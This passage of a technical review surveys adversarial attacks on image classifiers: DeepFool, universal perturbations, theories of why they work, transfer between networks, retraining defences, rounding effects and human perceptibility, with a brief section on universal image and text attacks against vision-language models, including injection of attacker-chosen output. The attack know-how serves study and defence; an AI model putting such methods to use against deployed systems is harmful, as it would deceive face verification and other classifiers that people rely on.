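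The group's second theorem extends this to many dimensions. It assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary has a positive curvature of at least κ, along most directions and near almost all images. A universal perturbation then exists with a norm of roughly

1 / (κ√m) + 1 / √κ

in units of the distance to the boundary. Both terms shrink as the curvature increases. The theorem also predicts that random vectors from this subspace will usually work.

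To test the prediction on LeNet, the small network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the group found the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training images. At each point they computed the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary curves. They averaged these matrices and kept the directions with the most positive curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of validation images, and were one-fifth as long as random noise would need to be to fool most of them. The original algorithm had a similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

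This is stronger evidence than the 38% test because the attack follows from the theory and performs almost as well as the algorithm. However, the evidence comes from a small network and small images. For CaffeNet, the group instead plotted slices of the decision boundary along a pattern from the original algorithm. These slices had strong positive curvature, even though the algorithm isn't designed to find it, while slices along random directions were nearly flat.

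A subspace full of effective patterns would also explain why the algorithm finds a different one each time and why training against a few of them helps little. In the 2016 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on images containing ten universal patterns. A newly computed pattern still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining, and further rounds of retraining brought no improvement.

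*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, points out that how easily an attack fools an image depends on the image's distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. But curvature matters for universal perturbations because the boundary curves in the same directions around many images.

### Directions the network uses to classify

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the curved directions are not accidental weak spots that better training could remove. For each class, they found the directions in which its boundary curves most and moved images along them. Moving far enough either way along a positively curved direction made the network assign images of other classes to that class. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer changed its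 label to "frog", and the same stripes worked on other pictures. Moving along negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, while moving along flat directions had almost no effect.

They then kept only the images' components in selected directions. With a fairly small number of highly curved directions, the network could often classify about as well as before. The network therefore relies on these directions as features, even though the stripes look nothing like a frog to a person.

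Jetley and colleagues also applied a singular value decomposition to a collection of DeepFool perturbations. Keeping the leading directions preserved accuracy much as keeping the most curved ones did, so the two geometric explanations, one based on normals and the other on curvature, seem to identify similar features. In the LeNet test, however, the curved directions made better universal perturbations.

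If the network needs these features, suppressing them should reduce its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking images for AlexNet, another early ImageNet classifier, from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 55.8%, while the fooling rate of DeepFool perturbations made for the original images fell from 100% to 32.75%. Tripling the length of the perturbations brought the fooling rate back to 88.95%, so resizing gives little protection against larger perturbations. DeepFool's perturbations only just cross the decision boundary, and resizing had mainly undone that crossing, while the network remained vulnerable in the directions it still used.

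### Disturbing an early layer

A universal pattern can also come from a calculation that never looks for a decision boundary. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) chose a hidden layer, one of the intermediate stages of the network, and looked for the pattern that would change its output most. For a small pattern v, the change is approximately J(x)v, where the Jacobian J(x) is a matrix containing the slope of every output of the layer with respect to every pixel value. They looked for the v that maximizes

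Σ ‖J(x)v‖^q, summed over the sample images, with ‖v‖∞ = 10

where the norm in the sum is the ℓq norm and q sets how heavily the largest changes count. If both norms were ℓ2, with q = 2, the answer would be the ordinary first singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another.

For 64 images, storing the stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets avoided this with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial pattern by the matrix and then by its transpose. The components that the layer amplifies most grow fastest and soon dominate. With an ℓ∞ limit, each round keeps only the signs of the result, so every value in the finished pattern is either +10 or −10. If the training loss replaces the layer and only one image is used, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign step.

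Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images to build a pattern that fooled VGG-19, an object classifier, on about 60% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With 16 images, the rate was 56%. They estimate that the DeepFool-based algorithm would need around 3,000 images to reach a similar rate, though with that many it can reach higher rates. Layers near the input tended to give better patterns, and the patterns resembled arrays of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the patterns work by disrupting edge detection, which happens early in image networks.

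A larger change in a layer's output did not always fool more images. One layer of VGG-19 had a singular value of about 785 and produced the pattern that fooled 60% of images, while a later layer had a singular value of about 3,064 and produced one that fooled only 52%. The method finds patterns that change one layer's output, but whether the label changes depends on how the rest of the network processes that output.

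This explanation applies more readily to face verification than explanations based on decision boundaries do. A face network computes its embeddings from the same kind of early layers, so a pattern that disrupts those layers could change the embedding without being aimed at any class. If the attacker adds the pattern to both pictures in a pair, however, it could shift both embeddings in similar ways and leave their similarity largely intact. Khrulkov and Oseledets tested only object classifiers, so their results do not show which effect would be larger.

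### The pattern as the dominant feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that, to the network, the universal pattern is the main content of a perturbed image and the photograph is the noise. This reverses the usual view of a perturbed image as a photograph with some noise added.

They based this on the raw class scores from VGG-19. They ran the network on an image alone, on a pattern alone and on the sum of the two, which gave three lists of 1,000 scores. They then calculated how closely the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part. A correlation of 1 means two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

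To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. In one example, the network's scores for the sum correlated 0.88 with its scores for one photograph and 0.19 with its scores for the other, and it gave the sum the first photograph's label. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those 445, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

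When a universal pattern designed to make the network output "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the network's scores for the sum correlated strongly with its scores for the pattern alone and hardly at all with its scores for the photograph alone. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added instead, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the correlation with the photograph's scores was still 0.91. With perturbations made for one particular image, the photograph still influenced the scores more than the perturbation did. The network's response to such a perturbation alone resembled its response to noise, and the perturbation produced the wrong label only when combined with its own image.

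If photographs act only as background noise, an attacker should be able to build a universal pattern from unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues built patterns using Pascal VOC, a different collection of photographs. These patterns changed the label that VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, gave to 92.2% of ImageNet test images, and 74.7% of the test images received the attacker's chosen label. Patterns built with ImageNet's own training images did only slightly better. But plain white images and random noise worked less well as the background, so the photographs must contribute something that these do not.

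Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) report similar evidence in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They measured the entropy of each layer, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deepest layers the perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the pattern alone. They conclude that a few features from the pattern dominate the prediction. However, their patterns all aimed at a chosen class and came from the method of Zhang and colleagues, so they did not separately test other kinds of universal perturbation.

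The difference matters because the original algorithm does not aim at a chosen class. Zhang and colleagues tested an untargeted pattern, which they built by optimizing the class scores directly, without DeepFool. It still influenced the scores more than the photograph did, but by a smaller margin. The patterns of Khrulkov and Oseledets fit the idea less well, because they often left the network unsure, and a dominant feature ought to produce a more confident answer. VGG-19 labeled one photograph "mashed potato" with a probability of 68.3%, but after the attack its top answer was "flatworm", at only 26.5%.

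Zhang and colleagues' explanation is compatible with curvature, although they present it as an alternative. Jetley and colleagues had already found that the curved directions act as features of particular classes. The remaining disagreement is over whether the pattern contains a feature of its own or works because of how the boundary bends around each image. No experiment described here tests which is right, and in their 2021 survey Zhang and colleagues describe research into the cause as "still in its infancy". For patterns built with DeepFool, as in this section's algorithm, curvature has more direct support because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it along those very patterns.

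## Experiments on object classifiers: perturbation size, fooling rates and transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, using the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet. They compared the relative size of its perturbations with that of the fast gradient sign method's and, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with that of perturbations found by Szegedy and colleagues' search.

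| Network | Images | DeepFool | Gradient sign | Search by Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

*Average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation as a share of the image's norm.*

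DeepFool's perturbations were between 4% and 23% shorter than those of the older search, and DeepFool was at least 30 times as fast. For LeNet on MNIST, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image on a 2015 laptop, while the search took more than 4 seconds. The gradient-sign step was faster still, taking 80 milliseconds for GoogLeNet on a graphics card, a tenth of DeepFool's time.

The ratios are much smaller for ImageNet than for MNIST. This fits the argument that small changes add up over many pixels. But the networks also differ, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so more decision boundaries could lie near an image.

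For a photograph with the average ImageNet norm of 50,000, the ratios correspond to perturbation lengths of about 135 for CaffeNet and 95 for GoogLeNet. Both are longer than the distance of about 50 to the decision boundary implied by the random-noise calculation for universal perturbations. The difference may arise because that calculation was for most images, whereas a few images far from the boundary can raise an average, and because DeepFool gives only upper bounds. The paper's text describes the perturbations as 1,000 times smaller than the image, but the ratios in its table imply about 370 times for CaffeNet and 530 times for GoogLeNet.

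They also call the perturbations hardly perceptible. They support this with example pictures and did not test it on viewers.

### How the gradient-sign comparison was set up

GoogLeNet's ratios of 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for the gradient-sign method suggest that DeepFool's perturbations are about 25 times shorter. Part of this gap comes from how the DeepFool paper chose the gradient-sign method's step size, ε. It used the smallest ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the images and applied it to every image, so images close to the decision boundary received much longer perturbations than they needed. On some datasets, even a very large ε did not cause the network to misclassify every image.

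Suppose ten images need steps of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to fool a classifier. A single step size must be at least 9 to fool nine of them, while steps fitted to each image would average 5.5. DeepFool fits its perturbation to each image, so its average perturbation would be smaller than that of a method using a single step size, even if both found equally good directions.

The size difference also depends on the norm. The gradient-sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which keeps the ℓ∞ norm small but makes the ℓ2 norm large. When the group repeated the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, DeepFool's perturbations were between a third and just over half the size of the gradient-sign ones, compared with between a fifth and just over a quarter in the ℓ2 norm. The group reported no ℓ∞ results for ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of the 25-fold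 gap would remain in that norm.

### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network for five more passes through its training set, with every image perturbed and the learning rate halved. Training on DeepFool's images made the average DeepFool perturbation about 50% longer for the MNIST networks and 40% longer for Network in Network. Training on gradient-sign images made some networks less robust.

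It also made all four networks less accurate on ordinary test images:

| Network | Error after ordinary training | After training on DeepFool images | After training on gradient-sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The group suspected that the gradient-sign perturbations were too large. To test this, they doubled and tripled the length of DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and the resulting networks were less robust. A digit "1" with an enlarged perturbation can start to look like a "7", so training a network to call it "1" teaches it something false. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that gradient-sign training reduced the error on MNIST, but they mixed the adversarial term into the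 training loss instead of training only on perturbed images.

The robustness figures have a weakness because the group measured them with DeepFool, which had also produced the training images. A network could score better because its boundaries had moved away from the images, or because DeepFool had become worse at finding the boundaries.

A later experiment by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with SuperDeepFool, their improved version of DeepFool, and compared it with a network other researchers had trained with DDN, another attack that looks for small perturbations. They tested both networks with several attacks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ALMA, which neither network had trained against, needed a median ℓ2 norm of 1.06 to fool the SuperDeepFool-trained network and 0.71 to fool the DDN-trained one. Under AutoAttack,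 a standard combination of four attacks, the SuperDeepFool-trained network classified 83.1% of images correctly when perturbations could have an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.3, compared with 78.1% for the DDN-trained network. At a limit of 0.5, the difference shrank to 0.6 percentage points. Training on near-minimal perturbations does seem to help, but how much depends on the attack and the limit.

### Shorter perturbations than DeepFool's

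SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of DeepFool's perturbation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, finds the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along that direction. Shortening the perturbation in this way may restore the original label. If it does, the method runs DeepFool again from the new point.

The earlier example with the score x₁x₂ shows the effect. Starting from (2, 1), two DeepFool steps gave a total perturbation of about (−0.425, −1), although changing the second pixel alone would have been enough. At the final point, the gradient is about (0.003, 1.575), almost entirely in the direction of the second pixel. Keeping only the part of the perturbation along this gradient leaves about (−0.002, −0.998), which removes nearly all the unnecessary change to the first pixel.

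On ImageNet, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the methods on two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with perturbed images to make it more robust, which is called adversarial training.

| Attack | Gradient computations | Median ℓ2, ordinary network | Median ℓ2, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 23 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
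| Carlini and Wagner | 82,667 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| ALMA | 100 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| SuperDeepFool | 37 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

*Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The gradient counts are averages per image for the ordinary network.*

Multiplying these lengths by 255 makes them comparable with those from 2015. DeepFool's median of 0.31 becomes 79, not far from the average of about 95 for GoogLeNet, and SuperDeepFool's 0.09 becomes 23. A length of 23 is only about 0.0005 of an image norm of 50,000, so the boundary lies much closer to the image than the DeepFool experiments suggested.

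DeepFool's perturbations are longer than SuperDeepFool's mostly because of their direction. For a large CIFAR-10 network, shortening DeepFool's perturbations with a line search, which leaves their direction unchanged, reduced the median length only from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool's median was 0.09. In another comparison in the same paper, DeepFool's median on this network was 0.26, so its perturbations were between two and three times as long as SuperDeepFool's. The ratio was similar for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, with medians of 0.29 and 0.10.

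The excess length varies between networks, so DeepFool may rank their robustness incorrectly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small region. Adding max-pooling raised DeepFool's median perturbation length from 0.40 to 0.90, which suggests that the network had become more than twice as robust. SuperDeepFool's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. The DeepFool paper warned, using the gradient-sign method as its example, that inaccurate attacks could lead to wrong conclusions about robustness, and this warning also applies to DeepFool.

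DeepFool's first author also co-wrote SuperDeepFool, so the criticism does not come from a rival group, though the group was testing its own new attack against older ones. *AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), is an outside comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including DeepFool but not SuperDeepFool. It allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

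The benchmark scores attacks by "optimality". For each image, it takes the shortest perturbation found by any attack as the best estimate of the minimum. It then compares how quickly accuracy falls, as the permitted length grows, under one attack and under these best perturbations. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly and the best perturbations have lengths 1 and 3, while another attack finds lengths 2 and 4. The scale stops at 3, the length of the longest best perturbation, so the 4 counts as 3. The best perturbations average 2, which is 1 below the limit, and the other attack's average 2.5, which is 0.5 below it, so that attack scores 0.5 / 1 = 50%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are twice as long as necessary.

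Across five CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's better implementations scored 40.6% in the ℓ2 norm, against 92.9% for DDN, the top attack. In the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool scored 46.8% and the best attack 97.6%. DeepFool was among the five worst attacks under both norms.

DeepFool's scores varied widely between the networks. It scored 67.2% on the only undefended network and 0.9% on one whose defence disrupts gradients. Without the latter, its average would rise to about 50%. DeepFool was much faster than the leading attacks. It finished in 21 seconds on the undefended network, while DDN took 262 seconds.

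DeepFool's results also depended on the software used. Cinà and colleagues found that the version in the ART attack library scored 47.9% on the undefended network and changed only 78.1% of the labels, while the version in the Foolbox library scored 67.2% and changed 100%. The implementation is therefore an important detail to report with DeepFool results.

DeepFool is still useful for quickly changing the label a classifier assigns with a fairly small perturbation, but it is out of date as a way to estimate the smallest perturbation that does so.

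### How often universal patterns fool new images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations for six ImageNet classifiers designed between about 2012 and 2016. They measured the fooling rates on 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used.

| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ2 norm up to 2,000 | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ norm up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
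| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The fooling rates on the 10,000 images used to build the patterns were at most 2.5 percentage points higher than on the validation set, so the patterns also worked on new images. Smaller sets produced less effective patterns, but even with 500 images, half the number of classes, the algorithm produced a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

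The limits in the two columns allow different amounts of change. A pattern that moves all 150,528 values of a photograph by 10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the limit in the first column. Even so, the ℓ∞ patterns had lower fooling rates on four of the six networks. The algorithm stops once it reaches its target fooling rate, so each rate is a lower bound on the highest rate that a pattern within the limit can achieve.

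The ℓ2 results also allow a rough comparison with the gradient-sign method. On GoogLeNet, the gradient-sign step that caused 90% of images to be misclassified had a ratio of 0.047, or a length of about 2,350 for an average photograph. The universal pattern was shorter, at 2,000, and changed 82% of the labels. That is surprisingly close for a fixed pattern not adapted to any of the validation images, since the gradient-sign method computes a separate perturbation for each image. The percentages are not quite equivalent, because GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3% of the images before any attack.

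Such errors also affect how we should read a fooling rate, which counts every change of label, including changes from one wrong label to another and from a wrong label to the right one. The rate therefore does not measure how far accuracy fell.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes its patterns as nearly invisible, like DeepFool's perturbations, and shows examples on images from ImageNet and a phone camera. But a universal pattern of length 2,000 is about 15 times as long as the average DeepFool perturbation for CaffeNet and 21 times as long as the average for GoogLeNet, so evidence that people cannot see DeepFool's perturbations would not show that they cannot see the universal ones.

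### Transfer between networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether universal patterns also work on other networks. They applied the pattern computed for each of their six networks to all six, using the patterns with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 10.

| Built on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | **93.3%** | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
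| VGG-F | 71.8% | **93.7%** | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | **78.3%** | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | **77.8%** | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | **78.9%** | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | **84.0%** |

*Each column is the network under attack. Bold figures are for the network on which the pattern was built.*

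On average, patterns fooled the network they were built on 84% of the time and the other networks 52% of the time. They transferred best between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, or the shallower CaffeNet and VGG-F. The group singled out the VGG-19 pattern, which fooled every other network on more than 53% of images. The VGG-16 pattern did slightly better, fooling every other network on at least 55.8% of images.

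The strength of transfer between two networks depended on the direction. The VGG-16 pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images, but the GoogLeNet pattern fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2%. A pattern's fooling rate on its own network was also a poor predictor of how well it transferred. The VGG-F pattern had the highest fooling rate on its own network, but it fooled GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and the two deeper VGG networks on fewer than half the images each.

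The transferred patterns, with a fooling rate of about 40%, probably did much better than random noise, but the exact margin is unknown. On CaffeNet, random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of labels. The group did not report the equivalent for an ℓ∞ norm of 10, which allows a larger ℓ2 norm, or for the other five networks.

All six networks were also trained on the same collection of photographs to recognize the same 1,000 classes. The results show that a pattern can transfer between architectures, but not whether it would transfer to a network trained on different data or for a different task, as it would have to if someone used an object classifier to attack a face network.

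### Labels that attract fooled images

The universal algorithm does not target a particular wrong label, so the fooled images could have been spread over all the classes. To check this for GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with one point for each label and an arrow from one label to another wherever the perturbation moved most images of the first class to the second.

The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows pointed to the same label. The researchers called these "dominant labels" and suggested that they take up large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points, but they did not measure the regions. If the network treats the pattern as the main content of the image, as Zhang and colleagues later proposed, we would also expect many photographs to receive the same label.

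Dominant labels suggest a possible effect on face verification that fooling rates cannot measure. If an attacker added the same pattern to pictures of two different people, it might move their embeddings closer together, and the system might wrongly accept them as a match. But Massoli and colleagues found that labels can also change while most verification results stay the same, so a fooling rate of 90% doesn't show how much verification would be affected.

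### Retraining against universal patterns

Fine-tuning protected networks less against universal patterns than it had seemed to against DeepFool. The retraining experiment described earlier, in which the fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%, used VGG-F, the network with the highest ℓ∞ fooling rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained it for five more passes through the training set, adding one of their ten patterns to each image with a probability of one half. They scaled each added pattern down to the smallest size that changed the image's label, because this caused less overfitting.

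The retrained network made slightly more errors on clean images. When the group repeated the whole procedure with ten new patterns, the fooling rate rose to 80.0%.

The high fooling rates are strong evidence that the retrained network was still vulnerable, because one working pattern is enough to prove it. The improvement is less certain, because the algorithm might have missed stronger patterns for the retrained network, just as DeepFool can miss a nearby boundary. The experiment also covers only one network and one simple form of retraining, so it does not rule out better defences.

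### Universal attacks on vision-language models

Recent research has extended universal perturbations to vision-language models, which process images and text together. These models may generate sentences or match images with captions, so changing a class label is no longer the obvious goal of an attack.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on this kind of matching. It learns one pattern for all images, within a fixed size limit, and a word substitution that it applies consistently across texts. The attacker has no access to the target model, its data or the task it will perform, so both perturbations are computed on a substitute model. The method is designed for transfer, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns for one network and then checked whether they transferred. The attack also works through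 the substitute model's image and text encoders, which produce embeddings, so it is closer in form to an attack on face verification than the ImageNet experiments were.

Success rates in this research are hard to compare with the earlier fooling rates. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about several images at once, such as which of two places looks more developed. It reports an attack success rate of 70.23% on one such model, Mantis-CLIP, even with a defence in place. The rates for VGG-19 and GoogLeNet look similar, but they measure how often the predicted label changes when there are 1,000 possible labels. A question with three possible answers gives a model far more chance of being wrong without any attack.

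For a classifier, any change of label counted as fooling, but an attack on a vision-language model can change the answer without making the model write what the attacker wanted. *VisInject* (2026) separately scores disruption, where the attack spoils the answer, and injection, where the model writes something the attacker chose. Its public data contain 21 universal images, 147 photographs altered using them and 6,615 pairs of responses.

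## How visible the perturbations are: pixel arithmetic, quality measures and human viewers

An ℓ2 norm is hard to picture because it depends on the number of pixels as well as on how much each one changes. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a kind of average change per value, in grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the divisor is about 388.

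DeepFool's perturbations have an average norm of about 95 for GoogLeNet and 135 for CaffeNet, which corresponds to changes of roughly 0.25 and 0.35 grey levels in the pixel values. A universal perturbation with a norm of 2,000 changes the values by about 5.2 grey levels.

Engineers who work on image compression usually express such differences as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

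PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMS change)

A higher PSNR means that the altered image is closer to the original. Making the RMS change ten times smaller adds 20 decibels.

| Perturbation | ℓ2 norm | RMS change, grey levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool, ResNet-50 | 23 | 0.06 | 73 dB |
| DeepFool, GoogLeNet | 95 | 0.25 | 60 dB |
| DeepFool, CaffeNet | 135 | 0.35 | 57 dB |
| Universal pattern, ℓ2 limit of 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.2 | 34 dB |
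| Universal pattern, ℓ∞ limit of 10 | up to 3,880 | up to 10 | at least 28 dB |
| Random noise long enough to fool CaffeNet | 20,000 | 52 | 14 dB |

*These are approximate conversions of the published norms, not figures from the papers.*

The conversions are rough because DeepFool's lengths come from multiplying an average ratio by an average image norm. An RMS change also doesn't show whether a perturbation is concentrated in a few values. If DeepFool changed only a tenth of the values, each of those would change by about three times the RMS figure, or 0.8 to 1.1 grey levels, which is still very small.

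Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe both kinds of perturbation as nearly invisible, but this fits DeepFool's perturbations much better than universal ones. A pattern of 5 grey levels could easily go unnoticed in a busy picture but is large enough to leave a visible texture on a plain one.

### What survives in an 8-bit file

An ordinary image file uses 8 bits for each value, so it can store only whole grey levels. If an attack raises a value from 120 to 120.3, saving the file rounds it back to 120. A change survives only if it reaches about half a grey level, and rounding then makes it a full level. DeepFool's RMS changes are below half a level, so saving the image could erase much of the perturbation.

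Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, calculated how rounding affects a perturbation that points in a random direction. If the perturbation's RMS change is above about 0.28 grey levels, rounding tends to make it longer, because the changes that don't round to zero grow to whole levels. Below that threshold, rounding tends to shorten the perturbation and may remove it completely. DeepFool's average is just below the threshold for GoogLeNet and just above it for CaffeNet.

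Rounding a perturbation to whole pixel values can make it longer but less effective. For example, if a linear classifier has slopes of (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, −0.4) and the attack adds those amounts to four pixel values, the score moves by 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.78. Rounding turns the perturbation into (0, 0, 1, 0), which increases its length from 0.88 to 1 but moves the score by only 0.7. DeepFool usually goes only about 2% past the boundary, so losing a tenth of the movement would restore the original label.

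Rounding could remove more of the perturbation's effect on real images. If the classifier were linear and DeepFool's pixel changes followed a bell curve, rounding would leave about 40% of the movement towards the decision boundary at an RMS change of 0.25 grey levels and about 80% at 0.35. Neither would be enough to change the label. This is a rough estimate, and a perturbation with a few large values would keep more of its effect.

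Bonnet and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the gradient-sign method, two iterative attacks and the similar attack of Carlini and Wagner, but not DeepFool or universal patterns. On ResNet-18, rounding to the nearest whole pixel level defeated all four attacks at the small perturbation sizes that were enough without rounding. This happens with the gradient-sign method because rounding removes a step below 0.5 and raises a step between 0.5 and 1 to exactly 1.

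They then replaced ordinary rounding with a method that uses the network's gradient to determine whether rounding each value up or down to a whole level helps the attack. The method ranks these choices by how much they help relative to the distortion they add, and makes just enough of them to change the label. Finding the right number takes at most 18 checks with the network. In one example, ordinary rounding left a photograph 0.23 grey levels from the original, and ResNet-50 still classified it as a street sign. The new method produced a version 0.32 grey levels from the original, which the network classified as a doormat.

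With this method, the attacks worked almost as well as they had without rounding. Saving to 8 bits can therefore defeat an attacker with white-box access only if the attacker fails to account for rounding. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner had already described a simpler repair, which rounds the image and then adjusts one pixel value at a time if rounding has weakened the attack. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) avoids the problem by searching only among whole-number perturbations. In one example, its attack changed the label of a flamingo photograph to "hook" after 388 rounds.

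Bonnet and colleagues checked 25 papers from computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that the attacks in 88% of them did not produce whole-number grey levels. They point out that the pictures printed in such papers have been rounded, so they may no longer fool the network. The same could be true of DeepFool's example pictures, which would make them weaker evidence that a working perturbation is invisible.

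Rounding hardly affects a universal pattern with an RMS change of 5.2. The rounding error is at most half a grey level, with an RMS value of about 0.29, and values at the ℓ∞ limit of 10 are already whole numbers. Even much coarser rounding may not stop a larger perturbation. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes tests that reduced images to a few levels with dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. With 20 levels, about 13 grey levels apart, the network still gave the attacker's result. With six levels, the true class regained some probability in several examples, but the wrong class still had a higher probability.

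If a test of DeepFool on faces passes unrounded pixel values to the network, it tests a perturbation that an ordinary photo file might not preserve. Unrounded values could also make detection unrealistically easy. Bonnet and colleagues remark that checking for fractions of a grey level would block most published attacks.

### What viewers noticed

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a perturbation had to be before people noticed it. They recruited 68 people online and kept the results of the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until the picture looked just noticeably different. Participants could go back to the original to compare.

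Each photograph had 268,203 values, so the RMS change per value is the ℓ2 norm divided by about 518, the square root of that number. One perturbation of the macaw photograph was made with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps. Participants noticed it at a median ℓ2 norm of about 1,049, which is an RMS change of about 2 grey levels per value. For a gradient-sign perturbation of the panda photograph, the median threshold was about 4 grey levels per value.

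DeepFool's perturbations, at 0.25 to 0.35 grey levels, are far below both thresholds, while the universal pattern, at 5.2, is above both. This is fairly good evidence that DeepFool's perturbations are invisible and that universal patterns are often visible. But Sen and colleagues tested neither method and used only three photographs. Their participants could also switch between the original and the altered picture, which makes small changes easier to notice. A border guard who sees only the altered photograph might miss a pattern of 5 grey levels, or take it for camera noise.

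In the laboratory study *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied DeepFool and five other attacks, each at five strengths, to 12 ImageNet photographs, which made 360 altered images. Eighteen volunteers with no special training saw each altered image beside its original on a 27-inch monitor in controlled light. They knew which was the original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

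Fezza and colleagues wanted the ratings to cover the whole scale, so they enlarged DeepFool's perturbations, using factors from 1.25 to 501 instead of the usual 1.02. Average ratings between 4.5 and 5 were still the most common, which they attributed mainly to DeepFool, whose perturbations viewers often could not detect.

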